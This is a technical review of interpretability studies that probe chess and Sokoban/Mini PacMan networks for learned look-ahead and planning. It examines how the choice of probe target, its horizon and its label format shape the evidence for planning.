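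The filters also raised the share of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. The moves usually share a square because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. Most of the effects were weaker in the other 17% of the filtered puzzles. In those, zeroing the one L12H12 weight that links the third move to the first had a smaller effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights.

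*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the results of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* also fit a network that has memorised patterns several moves long. Such a pattern would include the squares that pieces need to reach later, so a probe could read the third move even if the network never searched ahead.

The post tests this with Leela's value output, which estimates the chance of winning. If Leela finds the first move by calculating through to checkmate, that estimate should be high. On 1,895 composed chess problems with a single winning move, Leela found the move in just over half. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40% on the mating problems it solved and about 30% on those it missed. The estimate did not fall as the mate got longer, and Leela solved longer mates more often than short ones.

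Jenner replied that these problems are so hard that Leela probably finds many first moves partly by luck, which is why the original study discarded puzzles that a weak network could solve. The post concedes that its results also fit a mixture of pattern recognition and look-ahead. A probe whose target is a future move can therefore show that the network represents that move, but not how the network arrived at it.

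### Later moves and the opponent's replies

Jenner and colleagues probed only the third move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines in the same network. It used the original puzzles for lines of up to five moves and about 2,200 new puzzles for lines of exactly seven. Cruz calls the probes linear, but the appendix describes the same bilinear form.

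The probes became less accurate for more distant moves. On the seventh move they did only slightly better than probes of an untrained network, and patching that move's landing square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence at that distance is weak. The low accuracy also doesn't show where look-ahead ends, because the seven-move probes had at most about 2,200 puzzles for training and testing.

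Probe accuracy depended on more than how far ahead a move was. In puzzles where the first five moves all land on different squares, the probes predicted both players' moves with high accuracy, but the fourth move, made by the opponent, was harder to predict than the fifth, made by the player. A researcher who tested the moves in order and stopped at the first clear drop in accuracy could therefore have underestimated how far ahead the probes can predict.

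With patching, by contrast, Cruz found no type of puzzle in which a separate square for the second or fourth move, which the opponent plays, had a significant direct effect. A researcher who chose targets by patching alone would have left these moves out, although a probe can read them. However, high probe accuracy on the second move may be weak evidence of look-ahead, because the filter keeps only puzzles in which even a weak network finds the reply once the first move is on the board, and because probes on an untrained network also did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones.

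Cruz also found that the same ply can matter a great deal in one type of puzzle and hardly at all in another. Cruz names each type by numbering the landing squares in order of first appearance. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In an 11223 puzzle, the third and fourth moves also share a square, and the fifth lands on a new one. The table shows how strongly patching the last landing square affected the network's choice.

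| Last three moves | Three-move puzzle | Five-move puzzle | Effect of patching the last square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent lands where the player just did, then the player moves elsewhere | 112 | 11223 | strong |
| All three land on different squares | 123 | 11234 | moderate |
| Opponent moves elsewhere and the player lands on that same square | 122 | 11233 | weak |

The order is the same for the third and fifth moves and partly holds for the seventh. Similarly, L12H12 carried information from the fifth move's square to the first move's in 11223 puzzles and, less strongly, in 11234 puzzles. This suggests that the network may organise a line by how each move relates to the ones just before it, rather than by its number in the sequence. If so, a target such as "the fifth move" mixes puzzles where that square matters with puzzles where it hardly does. Sorting the puzzles by type before probing,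 as Cruz did, avoids a misleading average.

Sorting the puzzles also shows a risk in basing a probe's target on a mechanism. L12H12 stood out because 112 puzzles dominate the data. No single head had a strong effect in three-move puzzles of types 122 or 123, so a researcher who started with those might never have found the head on which Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe. But the probe is less specialised than the head, since the same form also worked on the five-move puzzles in which every landing square is different.

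### Two lines at once

When a position has more than one promising line, "the third move" is ambiguous. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and gave the next two moves in either line at least 70%. The squares of the player's moves all had to be different, and neither line could be a quick checkmate. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

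With the two lines labelled A and B, patching the landing square of B's first move made Leela more likely to play A, as expected. Patching the landing square of B's third move often had the same effect, and patching that of A's third move often made Leela more likely to play B. The effects varied between types of puzzle, and the four groups that Cruz plotted contained 36 to 111 puzzles each.

These results suggest that the network represents a third move for each line and that both influence its choice. They don't show a separate step that compares the lines. The probabilities of all moves must add up to one, so damaging the support for B automatically raises the probability of A. L12H12 appeared to carry information from each third move to the first move of its own line, independently of the other line.

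A probe's label should therefore name the line as well as the ply. If a researcher labels only the best line, a probe that finds the third move of the other line is scored as wrong, even though the network represents that move. The bilinear probe could in principle handle both lines, because the researcher can give it either first move and have it predict the third move of that line. Cruz studied the two-line puzzles with patching and by zeroing attention weights, but did not report such a probe.

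### Solutions that the network finds and then loses

Jenner and colleagues left out puzzles that Leela fails. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela does represent the right line in many of these puzzles. They used a version of the logit lens, a method that feeds an intermediate layer's activations into the network's output stage to show which move the network would choose if the remaining layers added nothing. In some puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output.

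They applied nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required Leela to find the rest of the line once the first move was played. This gave 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved ones. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line gives up material at some point. Leela mostly played a quiet move instead.

The same bilinear probe predicted the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy on forgotten puzzles and 90% on solved ones. Patching produced a similar pattern, with smaller effects. To check whether the network relied on the third move, Sandmann and colleagues selected 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. When they zeroed the weight in L12H12 that links the third move to the first, the winning move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared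 with 9.8% when they zeroed the head's other 4,095 weights.

They attribute the loss to a learned preference for safe play. To test this, they changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network also solved about a third of the puzzles in that set that no layer had solved before, so the change does more than restore lost solutions. The preference for safe play is a plausible cause of the loss, but the recovery rate does not measure how often it was the cause.

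In forgotten puzzles, the recorded solution and Leela's own play give different labels for the same position. The solution gives the third move of the winning line, while Leela's play gives a move from some other line. The two labels always agree in Jenner and colleagues' data because the data include only puzzles that Leela solves. If a probe were trained on Leela's own future moves, predicting the winning line in a forgotten puzzle would count as an error, even where the network represents that line.

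The probe also needs the landing square of the first move, which it compares with every square to find the third move. Jenner and colleagues could take this landing square from Leela's output. In a forgotten puzzle, Leela outputs the wrong first move, so Sandmann and colleagues supplied the right one. This gives the probe part of the solution. The drop from 90% to 79% may partly reflect harder puzzles, since probes on an untrained network also did worse on them. If Sandmann and colleagues had supplied Leela's move instead, the probe would have searched for the winning line from a square in a different line, and a low score would have been weak evidence that the network had missed the win.

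## Per-square plans against action sequences in Sokoban

Jenner and colleagues chose their chess target after finding where the network kept its later moves, while Bush and colleagues chose their Sokoban targets beforehand. They probed one Sokoban agent for both formats in the corridor example, arrows on squares and a list of coming actions. They found the arrows but little sign of the list, and concluded that the agent does not plan with such a list. This is a narrower claim than saying that the agent does not plan.

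### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, the player must push four boxes onto four goal squares on a grid with walls. (Players call these squares "targets", which are unrelated to a probe's target.) At each step, the player moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Walking into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make the level unsolvable. An episode ends when all four boxes are on goal squares, or after about 120 steps.

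The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, so it keeps a memory from one step to the next. It is also convolutional, so it updates the memory for each square mainly from the squares around it, with the same weights everywhere on the board.

In the version Bush and colleagues studied, the memory has three layers, each holding 2,048 activations in the same eight-by-eight layout as the board. The network updates this memory three times before each action. After 250 million training steps, it solved 97.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on.

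DRC agents were already known to behave as if they plan. They solve more levels when they are forced to stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives the network more time to compute. But complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in the network's memory.

### An arrow on every square

What happens on a Sokoban square depends only on the squares next to it, and the agent's memory has the same layout as the board. For these reasons, Bush and colleagues expected the agent to plan square by square. They defined two targets:

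- **Agent Approach Direction** is the direction in which the agent will be moving the next time it steps onto the square.
- **Box Push Direction** is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

Each target has five classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER, which means the event won't happen again in the episode. Both targets describe the next occurrence of the event, so once it happens, the label describes the following occurrence.

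The two targets always agree on a square that holds a box, because the agent can only step onto that square by pushing the box off it. They differ on squares that the agent merely walks across, where only the first target has an arrow.

One sentence in the paper defines the agent's label by the side the agent comes from, while the figures show its direction of movement. This makes no difference to probing, because switching definitions swaps LEFT with RIGHT and UP with DOWN in every example. Swapping the probe's corresponding weight vectors compensates for the change. But in Othello, the translation between "black" and "mine" changed with every move.

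### What one memory position reveals

The simplest probe predicted a square's label from only that square's 32 activations in one layer. Bush and colleagues trained it on 3,000 episodes (about 107,000 steps), using the same 160 weights for all squares, and tested it on 1,000 episodes from other levels. The table compares its F1 scores for the last layer with those of a baseline probe that read only the square's contents.

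| Class | Agent approach, memory | Agent approach, raw input | Box push, memory | Box push, raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEVER | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| UP | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| DOWN | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| LEFT | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| RIGHT | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| Average (macro F1) | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

The scores are similar in the other layers. The highest are for box pushes in the second layer, where the F1 score is above 0.91 for every direction.

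This baseline is weak because a square can have only seven kinds of contents, and the baseline must give the same answer for all squares with the same contents. Bush and colleagues therefore also gave both probes a patch of three by three squares. The baseline's macro F1 roughly doubled, to 0.46 for the agent's moves and 0.52 for box pushes. The probe on the last layer's memory improved much less, to 0.90 and 0.94. With patches of five by five and seven by seven, the memory probe's gains were again small compared with the baseline's.

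They took this as evidence that the memory for each square holds the plan for that square. This seems right about where most of the information is, but the neighbouring positions add something. In the last layer, the first enlargement removed about a third of the gap to a perfect score for the agent's moves and half of the gap for box pushes.

### Small changes to the labels

Bush and colleagues also tried variants of both targets, including one that dropped the direction and covered only whether the agent would step onto a square again, or push a box off it again. Scores rose only slightly. If the memory recorded which squares the route will cross but not in which direction, the probes would have done well on this simpler target and poorly on the directions. The researchers suggest that the small difference may come from cases where the agent will visit a square but has not settled what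 it will do there.

Another variant swapped entering and leaving, so its labels were the direction in which the agent would next leave a square and the direction in which a box would next arrive on it. With the single-square probe, the original label did moderately better than the reversed one for the agent and slightly better for boxes. The researchers had expected this because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square, so with the original labels both halves of the event belong to the same square.

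Choosing the wrong variant probably had only a modest effect because the two labels often agree. On a straight stretch of a route, the agent enters and leaves each square in the same direction. The labels differ at turns, at the two ends of the route, and on squares the agent crosses more than once. A probe with a slightly wrong target can therefore still detect a plan, though with a somewhat lower score.

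### Watching and changing the plan

A working target allowed Bush and colleagues to test for the other parts of planning. They decoded the arrows for the whole board at successive moments and found that the arrows usually formed connected routes, which grew forward from boxes and backward from goal squares. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, and then a longer one that worked. Their evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of such examples.

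They also made the agent stand still for five steps, during which the network updated its memory 15 times. The macro F1 of the decoded arrows rose over this time, so the arrows came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. In one set of specially built levels, the agent starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a goal square, but doing so blocks a corridor with another box at the far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridors were two squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when they were 14 squares long.

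The experiment testing whether the agent uses the arrows had 200 levels in which the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it can push a box to a goal square by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The intervention added the probe's vector for NEVER to the memory of the squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the memory of the square where the long route begins. It counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

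| Layer | Walking, probe's vectors | Walking, random vectors | Pushing, probe's vectors | Pushing, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors were about as long as the probe's. The random vectors' success rates varied widely between the five sets that Bush and colleagues tried, with a standard deviation of 38 percentage points for walking in the third layer. Their averages are therefore rough, but the probe's vectors were consistently much better in the third layer. In the examples, the decoded arrows on other squares also changed to fit the long route, which suggests that the agent formed a new plan around the edited squares.

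Leaving out the NEVER vectors lowered the success rate far more for walking than for pushing. The paper suggests that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares, and plans box routes differently.

### The action in n steps

Bush and colleagues also considered a second plan format, a list of actions such as LEFT, LEFT, UP, RIGHT that the agent would carry out in order. To look for such lists, they trained probes to predict the agent's action n time steps ahead, for every n from 1 to 10. This action has one label for the whole board, so each probe read a layer's entire memory of 2,048 activations. With five possible actions, each probe had 10,240 weights. The baseline was a linear probe on the entire raw board.

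The probes on the memory beat the baseline at predicting future actions, but only by a small margin. Bush and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that the agent plans "by directly forming planned sequences of actions". They think the small advantage came from the arrows, which let a probe infer something about future actions. A probe can't read the actions directly from them, because it is usually unclear which of the planned paths the agent will follow first.

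The two tests differ in several ways at once:

| | Per-square test | Action-in-n-steps test |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | one square | the whole board |
| Horizon | next occurrence | fixed offset of 1 to 10 steps |
| Probe's input | 32 activations at the square | all 2,048 activations of the layer |
| Weights | 160 | 10,240 |
| Training labels | about 6.8 million | about 107,000 |
| Score | macro F1 | accuracy |

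Each step of an episode provides 64 labels for the per-square probe but only one for the whole-board probe. The whole-board probe has about ten training examples per weight, while the per-square probe has more than 40,000. Labels from the same board are related, so the real gap is smaller, but the whole-board probe is still at more risk of overfitting.

Intermediate targets would help separate these causes. For example, a probe could predict, for each square, whether the agent will enter it in exactly n steps and in which direction. This changes only the horizon and keeps the unit and the probe's input the same. Another probe could predict, once per board, the direction in which the agent will next push a box. This changes the unit but keeps the next-occurrence horizon.

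The result is reasonable evidence that no layer's memory holds a list of the next ten actions that a weighted sum could read, because a whole-board probe with enough data should have found one. But the list could still exist in a non-linear form, or in activations that the probes did not read, such as the output that each layer computes from its memory and passes on. Bush and colleagues state that their method assumes linear representations.

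The result also does not rule out that the agent plans a sequence of actions in a broader sense. A path of arrows on the board is such a sequence, with each action tied to a square rather than to a time step as it is in the list.

### Why a probe can miss a complete plan

The n-step probes would probably have done poorly even if every arrow in the memory had been perfect, because of the limits on what a linear probe can compute. This is easiest to see with arrows that show the direction in which the agent will next leave each square.

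With such arrows, the agent's next action is the arrow on the square where it stands. Let P(s) be 1 if the agent is on square s, and 0 otherwise. Let E_k(s) be 1 if the arrow on square s points in direction k, and 0 otherwise. The next action is k exactly when

Σ_s P(s) × E_k(s) = 1

where the sum runs over all 64 squares. Every term is a product of two stored quantities. A linear probe can only give each P(s) and each E_k(s) a weight of its own and add the results. This is the Othello problem again, where colour was the product of whose turn it was and who owned the disc.

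Such a probe can still do a little better than chance by counting arrows. Suppose that each arrow independently points up or right with equal probability, and that the agent is equally likely to stand on any square with an arrow. Training then gives all arrows the same weight, so the probe predicts the most common direction. This is right 75% of the time with three arrows, 64% with nine, and 58% with 25, compared with 50% for guessing. Real routes are less random, so these numbers are not estimates for Sokoban, but they show how a probe can score slightly above its baseline when the memory holds the entire route.

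Later actions are harder. For the second action from now, the probe has to find the square to which the first arrow leads and then read the arrow there. If s + j is the neighbour of square s in direction j, the second action is k when

Σ_s Σ_j P(s) × E_j(s) × E_k(s + j) = 1

Finding the nth action takes n successive look-ups, and each term in its weighted sum multiplies the agent's position by n arrows. If we ignore walls and edges, the third action has 64 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 such terms for each direction, and the tenth has about 17 million. A single weighted sum must include all these terms, though a small program can avoid listing them by following the arrows.

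The network has to do the first look-up to choose its next action. If it keeps the result in its memory, a linear probe can read that action directly. The network does not have to work out later actions until it needs them.

Routes that cross themselves cause a further problem, which no probe can fix by multiplying. Consider again a corridor with squares 1 to 5, now with a box on square 4. The agent starts on square 2, walks right, pushes the box onto square 5, and then walks back to square 1, where the episode ends. Its actions are RIGHT, RIGHT, LEFT, LEFT, LEFT. The per-square labels at the start are:

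| Label | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of next entry by the agent | LEFT | LEFT | RIGHT | RIGHT | NEVER |
| Direction of next exit by the agent | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT | LEFT | NEVER |
| Direction of next box push | NEVER | NEVER | NEVER | RIGHT | NEVER |

Bush and colleagues mainly used the entry labels. These don't determine even the first action, because the arrow on square 3 points right and the arrow on square 1 points left, both away from the agent. The agent will make both moves, but the labels don't show which comes first. The exit labels do determine the first action, since the arrow on square 2 points right. Following them gives the correct move for three actions. The fourth is wrong because the agent is back on square 3, where the arrow still points right, and a next-occurrence label covers only the next pass over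 a square.

An agent can still act correctly on such arrows because they change as it moves. Once it has left square 3 for the first time, the exit label there becomes LEFT. But the labels at the start don't contain every action, so even someone who read them perfectly could not predict the fourth action from them alone. Sokoban agents often retrace their steps to fetch another box, so the starting labels must be incomplete in many levels.

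Researchers could measure the size of these effects by training the same whole-board probe on the true arrows and the agent's position instead of the network's activations. If this probe also barely beat the baseline, then even a complete plan of arrows would produce low scores for the action in n steps, and the network's low scores would not be evidence of weak foresight.

### Stronger readers

One response to the look-up problem is to use a more powerful probe. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained a convolutional network followed by a small transformer to predict an agent's next five actions in Sokoban. They counted a prediction as correct only if all five actions were right. Giving the probe a DRC agent's hidden activations, in addition to the current board and action, moderately improved its predictions.

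An ordinary agent without planning-like behaviour also gave a moderate improvement, so the improvement does not show that the reader found a plan. Chung and colleagues note that hidden activations may simply be easier to learn from than the raw board.

The result was much clearer for MuZero, an agent that searches ahead with a learned model of the game. The search simulates sequences of moves, and the predictor received the sequence it had visited most often. With 50,000 training examples, accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. MuZero's plan was already a list of actions, so it had the same format as the target.

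Chung and colleagues also tried a target tied to one square. They coloured a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within the next five steps. The DRC agent's hidden activations did not improve the predictions at all, although the per-square probes had read the agent's route from such activations. Tying a label to a square is therefore not enough by itself. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agent ignored the colour because it had no effect on the reward. Another possible reason is that the target depends on timing, which the arrows in the per-square plans do not record. Their predictor also compressed each set of hidden activations into 128 numbers before combining it with the board, which may have made it hard to look up a particular square.

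A probe could also predict the route one action at a time, using each predicted action to help determine the next. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) rejects this option because early predictions constrain later ones, so the probe itself may create the structure of a plan. The paper's decoder instead predicts all the actions at once from a fixed set of activations.

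In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) avoid the look-up through their definition of a represented plan. It requires that a simple model can predict the agent's action in a future state from the network's present activations and that future state. Because the researcher supplies the agent's later position, the probe only has to predict the action the agent would take there, which is what a per-square arrow records.

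### A second team's probes

Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, with the same three layers and three updates per step, for about two billion steps. The two teams worked at the same time, but Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their probe layout and some of their targets from Bush and colleagues, and the teams share an author. The agreement between the two studies is therefore a replication on a new network, but not a fully independent one.

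Their per-square probes read 192 activations for each square, taken from all three layers. They used the hardest set of standard levels and left out the first five steps of each episode, while the plan was still forming. Two of the targets closely resemble those of Bush and colleagues: the direction of the next box move at a square, and the direction in which the agent next leaves it. Two others add information about order, one by marking the box the agent will move next and the other by marking the goal square it will fill next.

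To test whether the network uses each representation, the researchers changed its activations so that the probe's output switched to a chosen alternative, then measured how often the agent's behaviour changed to match. This often failed when the forced move would leave a box stuck. They therefore also report a best case, which counts a success if any alternative direction works without getting the box stuck.

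| Target | F1 score | Behaviour changed, average | Behaviour changed, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next goal square | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Box directions had by far the strongest effect. The F1 scores alone would not have revealed this, since the next-box probe scored 74.2% but its edits rarely changed what the agent did. (The scores are not directly comparable with those of Bush and colleagues, because the two teams calculated F1 differently and used levels of different difficulty.)

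This ranking reverses the one in the earlier interventions, where edits to the agent's path succeeded more often than edits to box routes. Differences between the tests could explain this. Bush and colleagues built levels in which the agent only had to choose between two paths to the boxes, and they edited the whole short path at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the current square, in ordinary difficult levels, where the boxes largely determine where the agent must go. When they edited the agent's directions in a simple level of their own, with one box and two equally good paths, the edits did determine which path it took. They conclude that the agent relies mainly on box directions and uses its own directions as a secondary guide.

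The box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves correctly 50 steps before they happened, five times as far ahead as the longest offset in the n-step test, so distance in time does not explain why the n-step probes failed. The same kind of probe reached an F1 score of 84.5% on a network without memory, which has to recompute its plan at every step. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in an agent without memory and in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan.

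Taufeeque and colleagues point out that box arrows are an incomplete plan because they leave out the order in which the agent will move the boxes and the path it will take from one box to the next. They therefore added the next-box and agent-direction probes. Both features could be read from the activations, but editing them had little effect.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the agent's next action from the activations at a single square. Like the failed action probes, these probes had to predict an action a fixed number of steps ahead, with the same label for every square. Their F1 scores were 85% for left and about 92% for both right and down. A probe can therefore succeed with this kind of target when the action is one step ahead and the network has already computed it.

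In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later traced how a DRC network does this. Some activations isolate the next move at the agent's square, and others copy it across the board. Both predict only the next action. The network stores later moves as directions on squares. When two box moves pass through the same square, it has separate activations for the second, but a next-occurrence label leaves that move out until the first is over.

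## The horizon of the target in Mini PacMan

In Sokoban, Bush and colleagues could read the agent's route with a target that covered the rest of the episode. They then trained an agent of the same design on Mini PacMan, where the same target gave little evidence of a plan. A version that covered only the next 16 steps worked better. These two targets differ only in horizon, unlike those in the per-square and n-step tests in Sokoban.

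### Four kinds of horizon

Take one square of a grid and count time in steps from now. Let e(k) be 1 if the agent enters the square exactly k steps from now, and 0 otherwise. A fixed-offset target uses one of these numbers as its label, such as e(5). The other three kinds of horizon share a single rule, under which the label is "yes" if e(k) = 1 for any k from 1 to H. They differ in what sets H, the last step that counts:

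- In a window, H is a number that the researcher chooses.
- In a next-occurrence target, H is the number of steps left in the episode.
- In an event-bounded target, H is the number of steps until a chosen event, such as the agent reaching a pill.

If the label includes a direction, it gives the direction of the agent's first entry into the square by step H, or NEVER if the agent does not enter by then. Each kind of horizon fits a different kind of agent.

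| Horizon | What the target assumes about the agent | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | It represents the exact step at which things will happen | The agent knows its route but not its timing |
| Window | Its plan reaches about as far as the window | The plan is much shorter or longer than the window |
| Next occurrence | Its plan reaches the end of the episode | The agent has planned only its next few moves |
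| Event-bounded | Its plan ends at the chosen event | The agent is heading for something else |

If the agent plans beyond the window, a windowed target also requires the network to distinguish a square it will reach at step 16 from one it will reach at step 17. A plan made only of arrows on squares does not contain that information. The Sokoban network does represent timing roughly. In their later study of the network, Taufeeque and colleagues found short-term activations that predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term ones that predict moves from then until the end of the episode.

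The two Sokoban targets of Chung and colleagues are examples of the first two kinds. The next five actions combine five fixed offsets, and a visit to the blue square within five steps is a window. They compare such windows with a generalized value function, which adds up all future occurrences of an event but gives later ones less weight, so its horizon has no fixed end. They consider it harder to interpret because the sum can exceed 1 and is then not a probability.

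### The experiment

In Mini PacMan, the agent moves through a maze and eats the food on every open square while ghosts chase it. Each maze has four power pills. When the agent eats one, the ghosts flee for 20 turns and the agent can eat them. It earns 1 point for food, 2 for a pill and 5 for a ghost. Once it has eaten all the food, the next level begins in the same maze, with new food and ghosts. The episode ends when a ghost catches the agent or it spends 500 steps on a level without finishing it.

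Bush and colleagues generated random 13 × 13 mazes and trained a DRC agent with the same three layers and three updates per step as in Sokoban, again for 250 million steps. They trained their probes on about 23,000 steps of play, with one label for each of the 169 squares at every step. That gave the probes nearly 4 million labels, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain low scores.

They first tried Agent Approach Direction, which labels each square with the direction in which the agent will next enter it, and found little evidence that the agent represented it. This target seems so demanding because the agent must visit every square that holds food to finish a level. If it finishes, nearly every open square has a direction as its label, and a probe would need the agent's whole tour of the maze to predict these labels. In Sokoban, by contrast, the label for most squares is NEVER.

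In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave several AI research systems the trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, but withheld the published findings. Two baseline systems rediscovered only 6 to 19% of those findings, and almost everything they rediscovered was about probing. The systems' records suggest that choosing unsuitable probe targets early hindered their later work on plans and interventions.

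Bush and colleagues then found two targets that their probes could predict. Agent Approach Direction 16 is the original target limited to the next 16 steps. Agent Approach 16 also drops the direction and covers only whether the agent will visit the square in that time. The appendix reports no scores for other window lengths. Because the researchers chose 16 after some experimentation, the number is best treated as a rough guide to how far the agent plans.

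For each target, they again compared a single-square probe with one that reads a patch of three by three squares. Without direction, the single-square probe was accurate and the larger patch improved it very little. With direction, the larger patch improved the score a great deal. Bush and colleagues offer two readings and do not choose between them:

- The memory at each square records only whether the agent will visit that square soon.
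- The network does represent the direction, but spreads it over neighbouring positions in its memory.

The probes' errors could help decide between the readings. If the first reading is right and the network marks each square it will visit equally strongly, a patch of marks would show whether the route runs horizontally or vertically through a square, but not which way the agent will travel. The larger probe would then often confuse left with right and up with down.

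But if the marks are stronger on squares the agent will reach sooner, the difference between the marks on either side of a square also reveals the direction, and a linear probe can compute that difference. The gain from the larger patch is therefore possible even if the network stores no directions.

Bush and colleagues call these results "very preliminary", and they report no intervention on the Mini PacMan agent. The agents they did intervene on, including smaller and deeper DRC agents and one without memory, all played Sokoban. The Mini PacMan results therefore show that a probe can predict where the agent will go over the next 16 steps, but not that the agent relies on the information the probe decodes.

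### How a mismatched horizon lowers the score

If the target has the wrong horizon, a probe that reads a plan perfectly can appear to fail. Suppose an agent always plans the next 8 squares of its route, its network marks exactly those squares, and a probe reports every mark correctly. Suppose also that the agent will visit 80 squares in the rest of the episode, which is about the number of open squares in a maze of this size if its outer edge is wall.

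With a next-occurrence target, all 80 squares have the label "yes". The probe reports 8 of them and makes no false reports, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 8/80 = 0.10. Its F1 score is

2 × 1 × 0.10 / (1 + 0.10) ≈ 0.18

A window of 16 steps covers 14 squares if the agent crosses two of them twice. Recall is now 8/14 ≈ 0.57, and the F1 score is about 0.73. The network, the plan and the probe's predictions are the same in both cases.

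More generally, if the plan covers a squares, the label covers b squares, and the smaller set lies inside the larger, a perfect reading of the plan has an F1 score of 2 × min(a, b) / (a + b). The table shows this score for the plan of 8 squares.

| Squares covered by the label | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
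| 80 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

These numbers are for a probe that outputs only the plan, but training may produce a probe that outputs something else. When the labels cover 80 squares, a probe without directions does best by marking every open square, which requires no information about the plan. A baseline given only the maze could match its high score, so the probe would have no margin over the baseline, and its score would not be evidence of planning.

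A window of fixed length can't match every plan if an agent's plans vary in length. Suppose half of an agent's plans cover 4 squares and the other half cover 12. If the window covers w squares, with w between 4 and 12, the F1 score over all plans is (4 + w) / (8 + w). The score is highest at w = 12, where it reaches 0.80, and longer windows lower it. A label that stopped where each plan stops would allow a score of 1.

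### Plans that end at a goal

Bush and colleagues think this is roughly what happened in Mini PacMan. Even with the 16-step targets, macro F1 scores were relatively low, but the plans the probes decoded looked sensible. They mostly formed connected paths and seemed to develop step by step.

The researchers suggest that the agent has no fixed planning horizon. It often seems to plan a path to a goal, such as a pill or a ghost it can eat, so the length of the plan depends on how far away the goal is. It also seems to change large parts of its plans and to consider several plans at once. On this view, the targets the researchers probed for are "mere correlates" of the concepts the agent really uses.

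The explanation is plausible, but it rests on examples, and the published ones show 24 steps from each of four episodes. The probes that decoded these plans were also trained on 16-step labels, which teach a probe to predict "no" for any square the agent reaches only after those 16 steps. If the agent had planned further ahead, the probes could have missed the rest of the plan.

A researcher could test the explanation more directly with an event-bounded target, which labels the squares that the agent enters before it next eats a pill or a ghost. If the agent plans towards these goals, a probe for this target should beat the 16-step probe, especially when the goal is much nearer or much further than 16 steps away. The labels would still contain errors, because the agent may eat a pill on its way to something else or abandon one goal for another. The label would then describe a plan that the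 agent did not have at the time.

Another option is to probe for the goal itself. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes linear probes that predict the current subgoal in a gridworld from the activations of a six-layer transformer. Their accuracy rises from 30% to about 50% roughly halfway through the network. The subgoals governing the behaviour in that experiment were known, but in Mini PacMan researchers would have to infer the goal from what the agent did next.

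Some models of human choice also allow the horizon to vary. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) presents a method that infers people's goals from their behaviour and lets the planning horizon depend on the current situation, so it can change along a single route. It contrasts this with an earlier method that used a horizon of ten steps everywhere. The earlier method still predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited horizon did.

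### Whether training could have predicted the horizon

If the right horizon followed from how an agent was trained, researchers could choose their target before probing. The first thing to check is the discount, a number γ slightly below 1. During training, a reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight* also notes that earlier work in its field used the discount to represent planning depth.

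Bush and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.97 for both agents. A reward 16 steps away has a weight of 0.97^16 ≈ 0.61. At 115 steps, about where Sokoban episodes time out, the weight is 0.03. Because the discount factor was the same in both games, it can't by itself explain why the same target worked in one and failed in the other.

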